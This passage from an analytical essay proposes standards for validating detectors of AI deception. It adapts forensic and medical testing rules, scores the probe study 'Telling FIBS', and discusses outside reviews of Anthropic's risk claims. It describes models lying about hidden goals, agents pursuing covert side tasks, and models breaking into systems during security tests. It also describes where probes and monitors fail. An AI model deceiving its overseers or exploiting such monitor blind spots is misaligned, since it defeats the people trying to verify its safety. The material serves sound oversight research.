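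Nobody can infer an error rate from ordinary casework. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to a rate of one error per 11 million cases because the agency knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications, but he had assumed that every mistake came to light. PCAST also does not accept professional experience, certification or agreement among practitioners as substitutes for measured error rates, which rules out much of the evidence that vendors of voice analyzers offer.

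PCAST recommends checking validity in practice by regularly testing each examiner, ideally with test samples hidden among real ones. The US airport screening agency tests its screeners this way, by sending weapons and explosives through checkpoints in luggage. The tests also have to be hard enough, but the president of the leading US company that tests forensic examiners has said the profession favours easy ones.

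The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria without showing that scientists widely accept them, and had applied them inconsistently. This objection could be made to any exact cutoff. But blinding, advance planning and adequate samples are standard in good experiments, and medical researchers ask about much the same things.

### Medicine: what a report has to disclose

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. Such a study compares the test with a "reference standard", the best available way to establish who has the disease. STARD does not set a minimum level of accuracy, so a study of a useless test can satisfy all 30 items if it reports the poor results clearly.

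Authors have to state what the test is for and whether it will replace an existing test, add to it, or be used to decide who gets it. They also have to report how they recruited patients, whether they chose the cutoff before or after seeing the data, and whether the people reading the test knew the reference results or those assessing the reference knew the test results. The report has to include a full table of results, confidence intervals, any harm from the testing, the funding, and how unclear or missing results were handled.

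Under one item, researchers report which other conditions the patients without the target disease had. A cancer test that responds to any illness will look accurate if researchers compare cancer patients only with healthy volunteers. A lie detector will also look better than it is if researchers compare lies only with simple truths told under no pressure.

Bossuyt and colleagues stress that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties". They vary with the patients and with the tests those patients have already had. Likewise, a probe's sensitivity of 94 percent on one set of cases may not hold for another.

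Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that people follow it. After the first version of the STARD checklist came out in 2003, studies reported only 1.4 more items on average. STARD-AI, an extension for AI tests, followed in 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it adds items on where the data came from, how people labelled them and whether anyone tested the system on outside data. These items lengthen the checklist, which *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* names as a possible barrier to its use.

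### Eleven requirements for an AI detector

The requirements below adapt these rules to detectors of AI dishonesty. The numerical limits are judgment calls suited to a detector that selects cases for people to review.

1. The developer defines the target in writing. Voice vendors could retreat from "lies" to "stress" or "risk" when results were bad. To test the definition, two people use it to label 100 borderline cases, including misleading truths, omissions and honest mistakes. It passes if their agreement (kappa) is at least 0.8 and the developer's public claims are no broader than the definition.

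2. The labels don't depend on the detector. Polygraph studies that relied on confessions counted only the errors that somebody happened to discover. Testers should settle each label from logs, tool results or the model's answers without pressure before anyone runs the detector, and a person who can't see the scores should recheck a random sample. To pass, the share of wrong labels must be well below the error rates that the study claims to measure. If 1 percent of the cases labelled honest are really lies, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 1 percent, and nobody can use those labels to show a rate of 0.1 percent.

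3. The developer freezes the threshold before the test. Cooney and colleagues found that thresholds set on everyday conversations failed in audits. The developer records the detector, the threshold, any follow-up question and the planned analysis, then runs everything once on unseen cases. The detector passes if its false positive rate stays within the limit. Repeated attempts turn a test set into practice material. In a lie-detection contest in July 2026, teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, found that the leaderboard became less useful for choosing between methods once scores were near the top. The organizers had kept a private test set for the final ranking.

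4. The report gives sensitivity at a stated false positive rate, with intervals for both. A high AUROC can hide a detector that misses most lies at a strict threshold. The limit on false positives should come from the reviewers' capacity: a company with 100,000 honest runs a day and time to review 100 false alarms needs a rate of 0.1 percent of runs. The detector passes if the upper bound on its false positive rate is below that limit and the lower bound on its sensitivity is above a stated minimum. Showing a sensitivity of at least 90 percent takes 29 independent lies if the detector catches them all, 46 if it misses one and 61 if it misses two.

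5. The detector adds something to simpler methods. In Michigan, people who just listened to suspects did better than people using voice software. Testers should run the same cases through a trivial rule based on length or word counts, a text monitor, and the model's own answer to "Did you lie?". The detector passes if it catches more lies at the same false positive rate, catches lies that the others miss, or does equally well for much less money. The choice of cases matters here. In the July contest, the organizers' text monitor had an average AUROC of 0.96 on one dataset and 0.56 on the other, so a probe that scored 0.95 on the easier dataset would have added little.

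6. The detector rarely flags honest cases that resemble lies. Earlier probes flagged fiction and role-play. Testers can collect honest mistakes by finding questions that a model consistently gets wrong without any pressure, then add stories, role-play that the user requested, and frank admissions of bad behaviour. The false positive rate has to stay within the limit for each group. If 100 of 10,000 honest cases are fiction and the detector flags half of those, the overall rate rises by only 0.5 percentage points. EleutherAI's contest entry might well fail on honest mistakes, because it told a text monitor to call a reply deceptive if it contained a single confident falsehood.

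7. The detector works on new kinds of lie and new models. EleutherAI tried five linear probes on unfamiliar datasets, and each one ranked lies below honest answers on at least one of them. Testers should keep an entire kind of lie, such as denials of hidden goals, out of the training data and report the result for each kind separately. A probe fitted to one model generally won't work on another model's activations, so testers have to repeat the fitting procedure on the new model without adjusting it. The detector passes if it reaches the minimum sensitivity on every kind of lie that the developer claims it can catch.

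8. Rewording makes little difference. The follow-up question had a large effect on some of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes. Somebody who hasn't seen the results should write ten versions of the instructions and the follow-up question, and testers should also try transcripts with and without the model's reasoning. The detector passes if it stays within its limits on the worst version. A developer can settle on one follow-up question in advance, but can't control how users phrase their requests.

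9. The developer repeats the test after each change to the model. Further training can make a probe less accurate even if the training never uses the probe. Testers can reuse cases in which a tool result contradicts the model's statement, because the transcript settles the label. They can't reuse denials of hidden goals without checking the model's beliefs again. The new version passes if it meets the original limits at the original threshold.

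10. Outsiders run a decisive test and can publish the result. Clearspeed credits its 97 percent accuracy to a military validation that nobody else can examine. An outside group should choose the cases, keep the labels secret and publish a table of correct and incorrect verdicts. This requirement is met if the company can redact details that would help attackers but can't withhold the error rates.

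11. A written rule limits what a flag can trigger. California prison staff reportedly used voice tests to close complaints against guards. The rule should name who reviews a flag, what independent evidence they use, and what happens if that evidence doesn't settle the matter. To test it, the company hides cases with known answers in the reviewers' ordinary work, as PCAST recommends. It passes if the reviewers reach a stated accuracy on those cases and nobody imposes a penalty or relaxes a safeguard because of the score alone.

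### Research, screening and claims of safety

A detector that suggests which transcripts to read first needs less evidence than one a company uses to vouch for a model. Similarly, PCAST says police may use exploratory methods to look for suspects, but prosecutors need proven ones.

*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a February 2026 workshop where about 25 researchers discussed validation standards for deception detectors. They agreed that a system card, the document in which a developer makes safety claims about a released model, has to meet a higher standard than a research paper. They identified five essentials for any serious paper or deployment: establish the ground truth, document the method's assumptions, test its transfer to new data, specify the target, and describe the inputs used in testing. FAR.AI, which develops probes itself, drafted the original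 list, but the participants, who also came from AI companies, government institutes and universities, changed it.

The participants disagreed about whether researchers should have to document the intended balance between false positives and missed lies. Seven voted to require it, five considered it nice to have, and two voted for neither. One participant proposed requiring it only for detectors in use. Nine of 16 voted to drop the principle on whether a detector still works when developers train a model against it, because they saw this as a separate research question. The table includes both compromises.

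| | Research result | First-stage screening | Evidence that a model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cases | About 300 independent ones | Enough to put the upper bound below the rate reviewers can handle | Enough to do so in every control group |
| Sensitivity | Any level, with an interval | More lies found than by reviewing the same number of random cases | Lower bound of at least 90% on each kind of lie in the claim |
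| Kinds of lie | At least two datasets | Lies from the actual work, plus planted ones | Also denials of goals that a model acquired in training |
| Testers | The developers, with public code and data | Staff who don't know the labels | An outside group that is free to publish |
| Training against the detector | State whether the method is meant to survive it | Keep the detector out of training | Test a reserved detector on the final model |
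| After a model change | Name the version tested | Rerun stored cases | Repeat the full test |
| Effect of a flag | None | An independent check | No safety claim until someone explains the flag |

The last column is the strictest because a safety claim relies on the detector not raising a flag. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal it would deny, and the model denies having one. If a detector with 94 percent sensitivity and a 3 percent false positive rate raises no flag, the chance falls to about 0.06 percent. But in the free-tier setting, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe flagged false denials no more often than honest ones, so the lack of a flag would leave the chance at 1 percent. The developer can't tell from the lack of a flag which case applies.

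### The standard applied to one paper

*Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth and colleagues, is a good test of the standard because it is among the most thorough studies of probes so far.

| Requirement | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written target | Defined knowing falsehoods and excluded misleading truths | Met |
| Independent labels | Mostly used facts in the transcript, but kept only the hidden-goal lies that a monitor of the reasoning had flagged | Mostly met |
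| Frozen threshold | Set thresholds on the honest steps they then scored | Not met |
| Sensitivity with intervals | Reported it at a 1% false positive rate and resampled whole runs to get intervals | Met at 1%, but with too few honest runs to show 0.1% |
| Simpler methods | Compared probes with text monitors and the model's own report, but with no trivial rule in the main agent results | Mostly met |
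| Honest controls | Used honest runs and honest denials, without separate results for mistakes, fiction or role-play | Partly met |
| Transfer | Tested nine models and tasks unlike the training data, with weak results on one hidden goal and for free-tier users | Mostly met |
| Rewording | Tried three follow-up questions and used different ones for the two agent benchmarks | Partly met |
| Retest after changes | Fitted a separate probe to each model with a hidden goal | Not tested on an existing probe |
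| Outside testers | Ran the tests themselves, then released the data and probes | Not met, but now possible |
| Rule on flags | Recommended probes for monitoring and left their place in the process to further research | Not met |

The researchers could easily fix the threshold by setting it on 13 of SHADE-Arena's 14 scenarios, counting the false alarms on the remaining one, and repeating this for each scenario.

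A trivial rule could matter more than it seems. In the agent tests, the steps that count as positives all come after the agent has started its side task, so they tend to come late in the run. Suppose all runs are equally long, half are honest, and each side task starts halfway through. A rule that ranks steps only by how late they come would then have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1}{1.5} \approx 0.83$$

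Here 0.75 is the chance that a positive step comes later in its run than a random step of an honest run. The other term covers the steps before the side task, which always come earlier than the positive steps and are half as numerous as the honest runs' steps. This rule can't explain the probes' success. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would catch only 3 percent of the positive steps, whereas the best probe caught 73 percent of Qwen's on SHADE-Arena. The researchers had also balanced the training data for length, so the probes were unlikely to learn the rule from it. Still, an AUROC of 0.98 is less impressive if the rule alone might reach 0.83 than it would be compared with the 0.5 expected from chance.

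A smaller concern is that Claude Haiku 5.5 both labeled which steps served the side task and was one of the text monitors in the comparison. If it made similar mistakes in both roles, its score as a monitor would be too high. The probes still beat it, so this bias can't explain their lead.

As research, the paper is strong and covers all five of the workshop's essentials. A company could reasonably use these probes for screening if it first set the threshold on its own agents' honest work. The results don't support using the probes as evidence that a model is safe. Hollinsworth and colleagues largely agree, writing that a harmful persona may not be active when an auditor runs the probe.

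### Outside review with limited access

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made eight claims in support of the company's view that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. One was that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report gave four arguments for this claim, including the company's own alignment assessment.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusions during the company's check. The reviewers' best guess was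 that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The veto didn't prevent serious criticism in this case, but it is still a problem because readers can't know whether a company has blocked other reviews. Restricting reviewers to a written report matters more. A reviewer can judge from a document whether the company's conclusions follow from its tests, but would have to run the company's monitors on new cases to find out how often they miss a lie. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

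Access soon improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. It also said that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not owning shares in Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic couldn't veto the six evaluators' conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

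The first results show how much this right can matter. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely and say where they relied on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, although METR had seen far more than Jurkovic and colleagues had.

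A test of a lie detector should be easier to publish. Even if the transcripts have to stay secret, a table can show how many lies and honest cases the detector did and didn't flag, which gives competitors little they could use. Which lies the detector misses is more sensitive information, and some of the workshop's participants saw reasons not to make failure cases entirely public. An outside group could publish the error rates for broad kinds of lie and give the examples only to the developer.

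### Objections

The most dangerous lies that models tell naturally may be too rare to test a detector on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during security tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about, and no others as serious.

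The search was for unauthorized access, but a search for serious lies could turn up equally few cases. Finding four out of four known cases is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47 percent. These four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they are even weaker evidence of sensitivity to other kinds of incident. Anthropic initially missed one of them because an earlier search for relevant transcripts left it out. Because a detector can't flag a transcript it never receives, testers should plant their cases at the start of the process, before any such search.

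Rarity is a smaller problem for everyday false reports, because evaluators can label many of them with little effort by checking logs. For hidden goals, workshop participants most favoured a contest like the one Cooney and colleagues later proposed, except that the team trying to catch the model could also question it. A discussion group also suggested describing a detector as robust to a particular attack instead of as passing or failing. As Smith and colleagues point out, it is hard to establish what a specially trained model believes, so passing such contests alone supports only a limited claim about a detector.

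The standard requires a company to validate a detector before using it to support claims of safety, but not before using it for screening. This addresses the objection that strict rules would delay useful tools. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that recent incidents show that monitoring at the leading AI companies is inadequate, and that probes cost little. Under the standard, a company can still run an unproven probe alongside its existing monitors, have people check flagged and random cases, and use the results to validate the probe.

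In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and worries that talk of auditing is premature. Limits such as 90 percent could make an immature science look more precise than it is, which is a good reason to treat them as provisional. Her main point, that nobody can develop standards from opaque judgments, also strengthens the case for publishing error rates.

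A detector with a narrow target may miss the more dangerous forms of deception. EleutherAI found that existing benchmarks work best when a model makes a specific, checkable claim, whereas an agent on a long task might deceive people by omission or slanted reporting. Smith and colleagues doubt that looking for falsehoods instead of strategic deception would avoid all the difficulties.

Some lie detection researchers have replied that, for many factual statements, it is possible to measure whether a model believes them, and that it is worth knowing when a model asserts something it thinks is false, whatever its motive. They are right about such statements. Follow-up questions, which the workshop's participants rated highly, can extend the method to some omissions, but not when the model avoids the auditor's questions.

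The distinction between lying and role-play is also in dispute. Some argue that a language model may have no single real character behind its roles, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is "only" acting. For safety, it matters whether the model would drop the role when the stakes became real. A tester can partly avoid this dispute by asking whether the user knows about the role-play. Flagging role-play that the user requested is a false alarm, but a false answer given in character still counts as dishonest if the user expects the truth.

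Smith and colleagues argue that a detector that recognized strategic deception perfectly might not respond to a falsehood that a model produces by habit, so a poor score on tests of simple lies doesn't prove that a detector is useless against serious ones. But to show that it worked, its developer would still need the confidently labelled examples that Smith and colleagues say the field lacks.
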